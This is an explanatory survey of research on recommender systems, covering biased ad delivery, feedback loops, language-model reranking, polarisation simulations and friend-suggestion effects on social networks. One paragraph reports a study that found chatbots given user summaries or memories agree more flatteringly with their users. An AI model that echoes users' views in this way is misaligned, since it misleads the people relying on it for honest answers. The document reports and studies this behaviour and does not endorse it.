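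Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) measured the effect in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They bought job adverts with the same target audience and budget and ran them at the same time. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the adverts faced the same competitors.

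In another test, the researchers made images almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a blank space but software could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these adverts to men and women in nearly the same proportions as the visible versions. Users could not have been responding to pictures they couldn't see, so the skew must have begun earlier, when Facebook's software classified the images and predicted who would like them.

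The predictions might still have been accurate, since more men than women look for lumber jobs. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore compared adverts for jobs that need the same qualifications. Domino's and Instacart both hire drivers to deliver food, but Domino's drivers were mostly men and Instacart's mostly women. Facebook's audience for the Domino's advert had a larger share of men than its audience for the Instacart advert. The same test on LinkedIn found no such skew, so selling adverts by auction does not inevitably produce it.

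Political advertising works similarly. In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Ali and colleagues bought political adverts and found that Facebook charged more to reach users who were unlikely to agree with the adverts. A candidate trying to persuade opponents therefore reaches fewer people for the same money than one addressing supporters. This price difference narrows a campaign's audience even if nobody at the campaign chooses to narrow it.

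Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta withdrew the special lookalike audiences and built the Variance Reduction System, which it began applying to housing adverts in January 2023 and later extended to job and credit adverts. While an advert is running, the system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts later bids to shrink the gap. The settlement provided for court oversight until June 2026.

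Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the new system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. It reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement's targets were based on how often an advert appeared, not how many individuals saw it, so Meta could meet them while reaching fewer people. Adverts for shoes, films and political candidates fall outside these rules.

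### Language models as recommenders

Collaborative filtering can do little with a new video until somebody has watched it. A language model can read the transcript and compare it with what a user has watched. The model also takes instructions in ordinary words, such as "avoid conspiracy theories". Platforms are combining the two approaches. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its apps.

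*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) examines how reordering by language models might change political recommendations. The study used real viewing histories of American adults from 2021 and 2022. Automated accounts had replayed the histories on YouTube and recorded the 30 suggestions shown beside each video. The researchers gave three language models ten recently watched videos at a time and asked them to reorder the 30 suggestions to suit the viewer. The main analysis covers viewers who had been watching right-leaning videos.

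In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the viewer's political leaning had a 50% chance of ranking above one that did not, the same as in a random order. The language models raised this to between 59% and 71% and narrowed the range of political positions among the top ten videos. Of the three models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol also moved extreme and conspiratorial videos up the list.

Ranking by embeddings, without a language model, raised the figure to 69%. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to come from matching content closely to someone's history, whichever software does the matching. The test measures only the order of 30 videos that YouTube had already chosen for that viewer, so YouTube's 50% doesn't prove that its suggestions were balanced.

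When Ghasemian and colleagues told the models to broaden the range of views and demote extreme content, political diversity returned to roughly the level of YouTube's own order. The new lists still matched the viewer's favourite topics slightly better than YouTube's did, though less well than the purely personalised lists. Nobody watched any of these lists, so the study can't show whether viewers would have accepted the more varied ones.

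A user may tell a chatbot that they are a nurse, have two children and vote Green, so it doesn't need to compare them with other users to find this out. Since April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to use a user's past conversations, and rival products have similar memory features. Researchers have no list of 30 candidates to compare a chatbot's answer with, so they have mostly measured whether it agrees with the user.

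Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* and compared models' answers with and without this background. Summaries of the user, like the memories chatbots keep, increased flattering agreement the most, by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models adopted a user's political or personal viewpoint only when the conversations revealed it clearly enough. The sample was small and companies have since replaced these models, but the result is a reason to expect a chatbot that remembers its users to echo them more than one that doesn't.

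A chatbot can also narrow what people read without relying on memory. In an earlier experiment, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao asked people to research a disputed topic with either a web search engine or a conversational tool based on a language model. Those who used the tool asked more questions that favoured what they already believed, and a version whose answers supported their opinion made this worse. Part of the narrowing therefore came from the users' own questions. A search engine would presumably have shown them some unwelcome headlines anyway.

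### Is similarity a fact to act on?

In *Discriminating Data* (2021), the media theorist Wendy Chun argues that network science has turned homophily, which all these systems assume, from a finding that needs explaining into a law of nature. American neighbourhoods are segregated partly because of laws, lending rules and violence. Software that records only the resulting clusters will treat them as preferences and offer people more of the same. Its predictions then come true, partly because it trains on responses to its own recommendations.

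Chun went back to the 1954 study in which Lazarsfeld and Merton asked residents of two housing projects about their friends. They named both homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people, and its opposite, heterophily. Their analysis of how racial attitudes affected friendship in the mixed project used only the white residents' answers. Later researchers kept homophily because it was useful for prediction, but neglected heterophily and forgot how narrow the original evidence was.

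Recommender designers can reply that prediction depends on people who responded alike in the past being more likely than strangers to do so again. Without that regularity, no system could do better than showing everyone the most popular items. This assumption is also weaker than the one Chun criticises, that people prefer the company of others like themselves. Matrix factorisation requires tastes to form patterns, but two people with nearly identical vectors need not know or like each other.

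Inferred groups can also cut across familiar ones. A retired miner and a teenage student who both love early synthesisers may end up close together in an embedding space, although an advertiser in 1990 would have separated them by age, income and postcode. Ghasemian and colleagues found something similar in politics. They used artificial viewing histories to test whether the models favoured videos on the same topic from the opposing side or videos on other topics from the viewer's own side. For abortion and immigration, topic mattered more than side, so a strongly conservative history brought up liberal videos on the same issue. For elections, the language models favoured the viewer's side. When all the available videos were about one topic, every method favoured the viewer's side.

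Whether inferred groups reproduce the old divisions thus depends on the material. The advertising experiments show that they often do, even when nobody supplies demographic data. Chun's objection is strongest for advertising, because a job advert that only men see helps to keep the job male. The objection is weaker against the mathematics, which measures difference as well as similarity. X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, use the same formula to find notes that people with opposing vectors both consider helpful.

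## How feedback loops narrow or widen what people consume

Wendy Chun complains that recommenders train on responses to their own recommendations. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. A platform shows a user some posts, logs which ones the user clicks, and retrains its model on the log to choose what to show next. The log contains responses only to posts that somebody saw, so once a feed stops showing gardening videos, the platform gets no new evidence about whether the user likes gardening.

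### A feed with two topics

Suppose a feed covers only two topics, A and B. One user always clicks 60% of the posts they see about A and 50% of those about B. The feed starts evenly split. After each round, the software divides the next one between the topics in proportion to the clicks each topic got.

If the first round has 100 posts, the user sees 50 about each topic and clicks 30 about A and 25 about B. Topic A then gets 30/55 of the second round, or 54.5%. With more posts, A collects more clicks, and its share of the third round is 59%. The odds on A, meaning its share divided by B's, grow by 60/50 each time:

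odds after n rounds = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ

After ten rounds, the user sees about 6.2 posts about A for every post about B, so A fills 86% of the feed even though the user likes the two topics almost equally. After 20 rounds, A fills 97%.

This result assumes, among other things, that the software counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. If it divided clicks by views, it would get the same rates of 60% and 50% in every round, and a feed split in proportion to those rates would stay at 54.5% A. But even with correct rates, software that always showed the topic with the higher click rate would drop B after one round.

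Another assumption is that nothing enters the feed from outside the loop. Suppose the platform always splits a tenth of the feed evenly and lets the loop fill the rest. If s is A's share, it stops changing when

s = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

The solution is about 0.77, so A levels off near 77% however long the loop runs. Engineers call this kind of deliberate variety "exploration" because it also helps the software discover tastes it has no record of.

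In the example, the user also never gets bored. If the click rate on A fell by 4 percentage points for every 10 points that A's share of the feed grew, the user would click half the posts on each topic once A made up 75% of the feed, and the split would settle there.

Finally, the loop preserves chance imbalances in a feed. If one evening's browsing starts a feed at 70% A, someone who likes both topics equally will on average keep seeing 70% A. A researcher who looked only at the log would conclude that this person preferred A.

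### Within a person, between people and across everyone

The two-topic feed narrows what one person sees. People who worry about recommenders often have a different effect in mind. They may fear that people will watch such different things that colleagues no longer have a programme to talk about over lunch, or that everyone will watch the same few hits.

These can move in opposite directions. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) imagine four users who each consume one of four items, A to D, until a recommender gives all of them A and B. The first row below shows this example, and the other rows vary it.

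| Before | After | Each person's range | Overlap between people | Range across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | AB, AB, AB, AB | Wider | More | Narrower |
| AB, AB, AB, AB | A, B, C, D | Narrower | Less | Wider |
| A, B, C, D | AB, BC, CD, DA | Wider | More | Unchanged |

The second row is closest to what Pariser feared, but a platform that reported only the last column could claim that its users consumed a greater variety than ever. The result also depends on the unit of measurement, since two jazz fans with no artist in common look completely different when compared by artist and identical when compared by genre.

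### What simulated loops do

Most research on the feedback loop uses simulated users because companies seldom let outsiders compare a platform whose algorithm was retrained for years with a version that was never retrained.

A feedback loop can make people behave more alike even if their tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items became available and every user picked one item they had not picked before. Users had most of the information about how much they would enjoy each item, but they favoured items near the top of their recommendation list. The researchers compared four ordinary recommenders with a random one and an ideal one based on everyone's true tastes.

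Chaney and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two people have both used divided by the number that either has used. If two people have each watched ten videos and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should end up with some of the same items, so the researchers measured how far each recommender raised the index above its level under ideal recommendations.

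Training the recommenders only once made users' choices slightly too similar for a while, but the choices then drifted back. Retraining in every round pushed the overlap between users' choices above the ideal level, and it kept rising, but users didn't enjoy their choices more. This happened with all four ordinary recommenders, both for random pairs of users and for pairs that the software rated most alike. The users who enjoyed their choices least were generally those whose choices had become too similar to those of their nearest match.

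This loop pushes people together, whereas the one Pariser feared separates them. Chaney and colleagues suggest that mass conformity and isolated niches may both arise because the software relies too heavily on an early, incomplete picture of its users. In a preliminary test, they weighted the logged choices to correct for the recommender's influence, which both reduced the excess overlap and increased enjoyment. Dividing clicks by views in the two-topic feed is a simple correction of the same kind.

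The feed may also change users' tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates one user who sees five items at a time from a pool of 100. A number represents the user's interest in each item. At 0 the user clicks half the time, at 1 about 73% of the time and at −1 about 27%. Each time the user clicks or ignores an item, that number changes by up to 0.01. For about half the items, clicking raises interest and ignoring lowers it, while for the rest, clicking lowers interest.

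If a user starts out interested in an item, that interest tends to grow. At an interest of 0.5, the user clicks 62% of the time, so interest rises more often than it falls, while at −0.5 it falls more often than it rises. Jiang and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions like these, interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually go to one extreme or the other.

Over 5,000 rounds, every recommender except one that chose at random narrowed the feed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Boredom did not prevent this, because the software could drop the items people tired of and keep the rest. Interests drifted even under random recommendations, though much more slowly.

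Jiang and colleagues then looked for remedies. Adding a little randomness to a recommender with good information about the user's interests narrowed those interests faster, because it turned up items that reinforced themselves more quickly. Larger amounts slowed the narrowing. A growing pool of items worked better, and interests stopped narrowing if the recommender had to show every new item before returning to old favourites. But a recommender that had perfect information about the user's interests and always showed the top five items kept narrowing them, however fast the pool grew.

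The constant supply of new videos on TikTok and YouTube does much less to prevent narrowing if people's interests attach to topics instead of single videos. For example, a thousand new videos about one diet make the pool larger without adding a new topic.

The kind of narrowing depends heavily on the algorithm. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) started with the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They simulated two years of shopping, retraining six personalised recommenders every month, and varied how often shoppers accepted a recommendation, from never to always.

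The more recommendations shoppers accepted, the more evenly they spread their purchases over the categories they used. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of unevenness, fell by between 11% and 35% as acceptance rose from never to always. With most of the recommenders, however, total demand became concentrated on fewer categories. The effect on overlap between shoppers ranged from a large rise to a fall:

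| Recommender, when shoppers always accept | Change in overlap between shoppers | Demand across everyone |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, which passes information along a network of shoppers and products | +110% | More concentrated |
| NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation | −33% | About as concentrated as without recommendations |

LightGCN eventually recommended only items from the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF predicted purchases more accurately than the other models, so greater accuracy does not necessarily come with more uniform recommendations.

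The wider range for each shopper is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who buys equally from only two categories gets a perfect score for evenness. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to repeated purchases of items that were already popular. Their simulated shoppers also ignore price and brand, and buy exactly as often as the real shoppers did, whatever the software recommends.

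None of these three simulations includes opinions or lets people change whom they follow. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1. Each user's opinion moves towards posts within 0.45 of it and is unaffected by the rest. Occasionally, a user unfollows someone they disagree with and instead follows the author of a recommended post they agree with.

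When the software recommended the posts closest to each user's opinion, the network separated into like-minded clusters before opinions moved apart. Recommending accounts with shared contacts usually reversed this order. Polarisation took longer to develop with the opinion-based recommendations, but it ended up more intense.

If real platforms behave like this, researchers could study people after they are cut off from disagreement but before they polarise, and wrongly conclude that the isolation was harmless. It is far from certain that platforms do, because in this model a post from the other side never persuades or angers anyone, and the software identifies every user's opinion without error.

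### Evidence from music, films and podcasts

*Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014), an early study of real listeners, found the reverse of what critics expected. It examined a free add-on for Apple's iTunes that suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing. The add-on's website also let users see what people with similar libraries had played. The add-on uploaded the date users added each song to their library, including songs from before they installed it. This gave the researchers a record of what people chose before they saw any of the recommendations, which online shops usually lack.

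The study compared 858 people who installed the add-on in March 2007 with 858 similar people who installed it later. In the first group, the number of songs added rose from 97,226 in January and February to 173,088 in March and April. The comparison group added slightly fewer songs than before. The share of pairs of people with at least one artist in common rose from 24% to 46% in the first group and stayed at about 20% in the comparison group.

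Much of this increase came from volume, since two people who each add a hundred songs are more likely to share an artist than two who each add ten. Hosanagar and colleagues therefore drew random samples so that both periods contained the same number of songs. The share of pairs with an artist in common still rose from 24% to 35%. This remaining effect, somewhat less than half of the original, reflected a change in which artists people chose. Listening also became less concentrated on a few stars. After the adjustment for volume, people with very different tastes had moved closer together, but there was no measurable change among people with similar tastes.

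Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation could not have produced the volume effect, because its shoppers never buy more. But the iTunes study did not assign people to its two groups at random, and someone may install a music add-on because they have just become keener on finding new music. The study also left out people who uninstalled the add-on. The add-on's suggestions depended 90% on the music's characteristics and only 10% on listeners' behaviour, so its feedback loop was much weaker than a modern feed's.

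The evidence on films is more mixed. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues analysed MovieLens, a research website that recommends films. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the films the site recommended and those users engaged with both became less varied over time. However, the range narrowed less for users who took the recommendations than for those who ignored them. Interests may tend to narrow even without recommendations, perhaps because people gradually find out what they like.

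The feedback loop can also mislead researchers. Many test new algorithms on MovieLens ratings, which come from people who have been using collaborative filtering. Chaney and colleagues point out that such a test favours algorithms similar to the one that helped produce the data.

Spotify researchers have found signs of narrowing in music listening. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) analysed the listening of more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. The researchers gave every song a position in an embedding space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists lie close together, and measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. By this measure, two Beatles songs are less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant, whereas a simple count of songs would treat the two pairs the same.

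The music people picked for themselves was typically much more varied than the music Spotify picked for them. People who broadened their listening over time tended to do so by relying less on Spotify's choices. Those with varied tastes were also up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service than equally active people with narrow tastes, so the company has a commercial reason to care about variety.

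These are correlations, and the direction of cause is unclear. A radio station built from one song is supposed to play similar songs, and someone who wants three hours of quiet piano music may choose it for that reason. Anderson and colleagues also counted curated playlists as Spotify's choices, so the comparison isn't purely between people and algorithms.

Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast in a randomised trial. For two weeks in April and May 2019, all of them had a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose ten podcasts for the shelf based on each person's music history and demographic details. The other group's shelf held the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same sex, age group and country.

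The personalised shelf raised podcast listening by 28.90%. Holtz and colleagues measured each person's range by the entropy of their listening across 13 categories. Entropy is 0 if all listening is in one category and 0.69 if it is split equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with the personalised shelf. The diversity of listening across people was 5.96% higher. Taken at face value, the shelf narrowed individual listening and made people differ more from one another, as in the second row of the table of four users.

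Holtz and colleagues warn, however, that the fall of 11.51% is not a causal effect. The whole increase in listening came from people who would have played nothing without personalisation. Someone who tries one podcast will probably hear only one category, which lowers the average even if nobody else's listening narrowed. When the researchers included people who played nothing, whose entropy is 0, the personalised group had the higher average. Neither calculation measures how personalisation changed the range of podcasts played by people who would have listened anyway.

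The trial wasn't designed to show whether recommendations reduce listening diversity over time, though Barlacchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that they do. Spotify prepared both sets of recommendations in advance, never updated them, and hid the shelf once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the trial tested personalisation without a feedback loop.

It also used a different baseline from the iTunes study. The add-on's users had previously found music however they could, whereas Spotify's comparison group got a list of hits, which is bound to give people something in common. Both results could be right, because personalised suggestions can widen the range of music someone had before and still leave them with less in common with other listeners than a shared list of hits would.

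The results of other experiments conflict in similar ways. Holtz and colleagues describe one by Claussen and colleagues in which personalisation narrowed what individuals consumed, even in parts of a website that were not personalised. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, a recommender left the range of what each person consumed unchanged or slightly wider, but made consumption across all users less diverse. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences in measures, algorithms and settings.

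Even within one service, the effect may depend on the listener. *Follow the guides* (2021) divided users of a music service into four types and found that recommendations by algorithms and by human editors could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type. French radio repeated songs more than the service's users did but often played less popular artists.

### How creators complete the loop

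People make the items that a real platform's software sorts, and they can see which posts do well. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that creators learn "what travels" from ranking, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. If a baker's patient lessons get 300 views and an angry review of a rival gets 40,000, the baker has an obvious reason to make more reviews.

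*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply* is a commentary, but experiments have studied how users learn from feedback. Ceylan and Wood (2026) report in *From likes to trusts* that social media users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes, even when the posts are inaccurate. This supports the first half of Clementson's argument better than the second. Likes come from an audience, so users would learn some of the same lesson from a chronological feed with a like button. Ranking presumably strengthens the lesson by showing posts that do well to more people.

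Creators can move apart even when their users' opinions stay the same. Suppose users' opinions on a local dispute are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Two creators start at −0.2 and 0.2, and the recommender shows each user the creator whose opinion is nearer. One audience then has an average opinion of −0.5 and the other 0.5. If each creator moves halfway towards their audience's average every month, they reach −0.35 and 0.35 after one month and end up very close to −0.5 and 0.5. The gap between them grows from 0.4 to almost 1, although no user has changed their mind or switched creators and the recommender still follows the same rule. A moderate user at −0.1, who used to see someone with nearly the same opinion, now sees someone noticeably more extreme.

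Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, built a much fuller model. Creators' opinions move towards those of the users they reach, while users' opinions move towards those of their friends and the creators they see. Everyone also feels some pull back to their original opinion. When the recommender always gave users the content closest to their own opinion, the creators formed clusters.

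The researchers then designed a recommender that considers the user's wider social network. As it included more distant contacts, fewer clusters formed, but the content matched users' opinions less closely. Schüepp and colleagues treat that match as the only source of user satisfaction. This is a strong assumption, since people also reply to posts that infuriate them.

Creators can adapt without making their work more extreme or more uniform. If a recommender can find 5,000 people around the world who want to watch videos of clock repairs, somebody has a reason to make those videos. Companies that commission content respond to the same data. Chaney and colleagues note that Netflix and Amazon were already using records of what customers watched and bought to decide what to produce. The supply could become more uniform or more specialised, depending on how a platform divides attention between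 hits and niches.

Experiments on individual users can't measure how ranking changes what creators post. Suppose researchers give 10,000 people a chronological feed for three months and leave another 10,000 with the algorithmic one. Both groups see posts from the same creators, who are still writing for the algorithmic feed that nearly everyone else uses. If ten years of ranking have made those posts angrier, both groups will see the angrier posts, and comparing the groups will not reveal the change. Clementson argues that small effects on individuals in such experiments are therefore compatible with large effects on what creators post. To measure those larger effects, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community or country, or compare places where a platform changed it at different times, and record what people posted before and after.

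## How suggested accounts and groups shape communities

A recommended account can fill part of a user's feed for years, while a recommended post is gone once the user scrolls past it. Link recommendation means suggesting accounts to follow or befriend, as in Facebook's "People you may know". Twitter introduced its version, "Who to follow", in 2010. Within three years it was creating millions of connections a day, as Gupta, Goel and colleagues reported in *WTF*, Twitter's own description of the service. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites some estimates that more than half the links in social networks now come from suggestions.

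Meta, X and LinkedIn tell users that they look for shared connections and common interests when suggesting accounts, as Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*. Companies can infer common interests much as they do when choosing posts. The effect of shared connections is harder to guess.

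### Friends of friends

People with a mutual friend often become friends themselves, which sociologists call triadic closure. Someone's flatmate and cousin may meet at a birthday party, for example, and stay in touch. Software can find all the pairs of people who share a friend at once and suggest them to each other. Since people tend to befriend others like themselves, we might expect these suggestions to narrow their circles.

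Suppose a town has two large groups of equal size, the supporters of two football clubs. People have on average eight friends in their own group and two in the other, and friendships are otherwise random. Maya's eight friends in her own group each have about eight other friends in it, for a total of 64. Her two friends in the other group each have about two other friends in hers, which adds four. She also has 32 friends of friends in the other group, 16 through her friends in each group.

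Eighty percent of Maya's friends support her club, but only 68 percent of her friends of friends do. This is because a chain of two friendships has two chances, rather than one, to cross between supporters of different clubs. If the software suggests friends of friends at random and Maya accepts them regardless of club, her circle becomes more mixed.

The result changes if the software requires more mutual friends. A given person in Maya's group is 68/32 times as likely as a given person in the other group to share a mutual friend with her. To share two mutual friends, the same chance event must happen twice, so the ratio becomes 68² to 32². For three, it becomes 68³ to 32³.

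| Mutual friends required | Share of suggestions from the user's own group |
|---|---|
| None (anyone in the town) | 50% |
| At least one | 68% |
| At least two | 82% |
| At least three | 91% |

Compared with the 80% Maya started from, requiring suggested accounts to share at least one friend with her widens her circle, requiring two narrows it slightly, and requiring three narrows it a good deal. Software that ranks people by their number of mutual friends will first list the suggestions that narrow a circle most.

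The percentages are only a guide. In a large town where friendships formed at random, most people wouldn't share even two friends with anyone. Real friendships cluster in schools, families and workplaces, so people often have many mutual friends, and what we can infer from them depends on how mixed those places are.

*On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the first step. In a large random network with any number of groups, linking a random pair of friends of friends raises the share of ties between groups if, and only if, people already favoured their own group. Linking two random strangers would raise it more. Few users would accept random strangers, so Abebe and colleagues also compare friend-of-friend suggestions with suggestions of strangers that favour the user's own group. In Maya's town, friend-of-friend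 suggestions mix the clubs as much as suggestions of strangers that favour her own club by a little over two to one.

Asikainen and colleagues had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, using a model in which triadic closure amplifies homophily. Abebe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that model's assumption that people favour their own group even when choosing among friends of friends. When all friends of friends are equally likely to connect, triadic closure increases mixing between groups.

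Real users probably favour their own group. In an experiment published in 2021, Mosleh, Martel, Eckles and Rand created Twitter accounts that appeared to belong to Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned 842 users to be followed by one or the other. Users were about three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party, with similar results for Democrats and Republicans. If Maya were three times as likely to accept a suggestion from her own group, 86% of her new friends would come from it, although only 68% of the suggestions did. Her circle would narrow at any ratio above about 1.9. Following back a stranger differs somewhat from accepting a suggested friend, but the experiment is evidence against assuming that users are indifferent.

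### When suggestions build on one another

Once Maya accepts a suggestion, she has new friends of friends, so the software has new pairs to suggest. Researchers have mostly studied this process with simulations. Many of these assume that people drop an old contact for every new one, much as people with limited attention must in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model.

The best-known simulation is by Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*. The simulated algorithm favours connections between people who already share many friends. This creates tight-knit communities that can keep diverging opinions because they have little contact with each other. The researchers call these "inadvertent echo chambers" because nobody in the model tries to avoid disagreement. Suggesting people with few friends in common made opinions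 more moderate, even in a population where some people move towards the opinions of contacts from the other side and others move away from them. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, the researchers argue that small changes to suggestions might therefore reduce polarisation.

Santos and three colleagues returned to the question in the 2026 study by Dantas Franco and colleagues, which combines mutual friends with similar opinions. In each round, every user accepts one suggestion and drops a random friend. Everyone then forms a new opinion:

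new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average influence of friends

The model represents each person's opinion as a number, negative for one side of an issue and positive for the other. Friends with stronger opinions have more influence, up to a limit. If nobody talks about the issue, opinions fade towards zero. With random suggestions, everyone ends up on the same side, so any lasting division must come from how the software chooses its suggestions.

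The chance that the software suggests someone to a user depends on the number of friends the two share, raised to a power. If the power is ½, a person with nine mutual friends is about three times as likely to be suggested as a person with one. If the power is 3, they are about 729 times as likely. A similar rule determines how strongly the software favours people with opinions close to the user's.

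Powers well above 1 split the network. Polarisation was greatest when suggestions gave the most weight to opinions. Suggestions based mainly on opinions produced two camps of about the same size with no ties between them, while those based mainly on mutual friends produced one large majority and many small opposing communities, though only at higher powers.

A weak preference for mutual friends had the opposite effect. When Dantas Franco and colleagues added this preference to software that strongly favoured similar opinions, the network stayed connected and both opinions survived. Opinions were least extreme when similarity of opinion had roughly half to three quarters of the weight. This fits the numbers in the example of Maya's town, where requiring one mutual friend still includes many people outside the group, but requiring several excludes most of them.

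Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, reach a more pessimistic result with a simpler model. A hundred simulated people each hold one of two opinions. At each step, one of them either copies a friend's opinion or replaces a friend with someone who agrees with them. When people could choose anyone who agreed, frequent swapping left about two large camps. When they could choose only among friends of friends, the network broke into many small echo chambers and isolated individuals. If the starting network was tightly clustered, the most common echo chamber size was about eight people.

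Veider and colleagues treat the friend-of-friend rule as the algorithm's contribution, but everyone in their main simulation also refuses new contacts who disagree with them. That preference is much stronger than the one Mosleh and colleagues measured. When Veider's team let one new contact in ten hold the other opinion, friend-of-friend swaps still produced more echo chambers than free choice did, but they mostly left people isolated. The model gives reason to worry about friend-of-friend suggestions to choosy users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the suggestions.

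### The algorithm's share of the work

*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to separating the two. The study ran 500 simulations for each of many starting networks, each with 400 people and about 5,500 links, and compared each network with a copy that received no suggestions. It measured echo chambers by the correlation between each person's opinion and the average opinion of the people they follow. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means everyone's contacts match them perfectly.

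Suggestions strengthened echo chambers when people already had mostly like-minded contacts but the network still had plenty of ties between communities. When the network had already split, suggestions made almost no difference, though some algorithms mixed the communities slightly.

The figures below are for one algorithm in the vulnerable kind of network. The algorithm follows random chains of links from a user and suggests the people those chains reach most often. Cinus and colleagues tested it under two theories of how people form opinions. In one, people move towards opinions close to their own. In the other, people pool evidence about a fact, such as whether a new drug works.

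| Contact a user drops for each new one | Change in correlation, opinions move towards similar ones | Change in correlation, people pool evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Usually someone with few links | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Usually someone who disagrees | +0.76 | +0.42 |

The algorithm is the same in every row, but its effect is small until users begin to unfollow people they disagree with. The echo chambers then become severe. Cinus and colleagues point out that this kind of unfollowing can create echo chambers by itself.

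Suggestions may even offset people's own biases. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which people give more weight to opinions close to their own. When this bias was strong, opinions polarised less when people were suggested new contacts than when everyone kept the same ones, whichever recommender the researchers used. The survey attributes this to recommenders often giving people more varied connections than they would have chosen.

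All these models start with a complete network, but Zhang and colleagues simulate one that grows, as real platforms do. It begins with 100 people in two equal groups, and five more join every round. The newcomers make some friends without help from software. Random friend-of-friend suggestions left the groups more mixed than they would have been without suggestions, while suggestions of similar people left them less mixed. Both effects faded after the suggestions stopped, but slowly, because newcomers kept meeting people through ties the software had created.

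Friend-of-friend suggestions also spread connections more evenly at first. After the suggestions stopped, inequality rose sharply, because established users had gained contacts through them and people who joined later had not. A platform that switches off suggestions may therefore leave its newest members at a disadvantage.

When a platform starts making recommendations may also matter. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) simulated users who see recommended posts and then decide whether to follow the people who wrote them. Over 50 rounds, starting recommendations in round 40 instead of round 10 reduced clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know one another, by about 10%. By round 40, people had already formed ties across communities, and these tended to last. The effect shrank to 6% with 5,000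 users and 5% with 10,000, where it was no longer statistically significant, so it may be negligible on a platform with millions of users. It could still matter on the small independent servers of Mastodon, which supplied the data used to set up the model.

### What suggestions did on real platforms

*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds that the most direct evidence is for effects on what people see, and that the evidence for effects on behaviour and relationships is weaker and less consistent.

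The effect of suggestions is hard to measure, partly because networks also change without them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, clustering was already falling, so comparing the network before and after friend-of-friend suggestions would have made their effect on it look about twice as large as it was. For suggestions of similar people, the same comparison would have shown clustering falling when the suggestions raised it. In randomised trials, suggestions can also affect the comparison group. If Maya receives suggestions and befriends Tom, who is in that group, his network changes too.

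The earliest evidence comes from the launches of Facebook's and Twitter's suggestions. In a 2016 study, Malik and Pfeffer used friendship records from Facebook users in New Orleans. When "People You May Know" appeared, the number of new friendships a day nearly doubled, and the proportion of triangles completed by each new friendship rose by 63%. The suggestions evidently sped up triadic closure, in which friends of friends become friends. The study covered a single city and did not measure whether the new friends were alike.

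Su, Sharma and Goel examined Twitter's 2010 launch of account suggestions in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*. Users at every level of popularity gained followers, but the most popular gained the most. This concentrates attention on a few accounts, a different danger from dividing the network.

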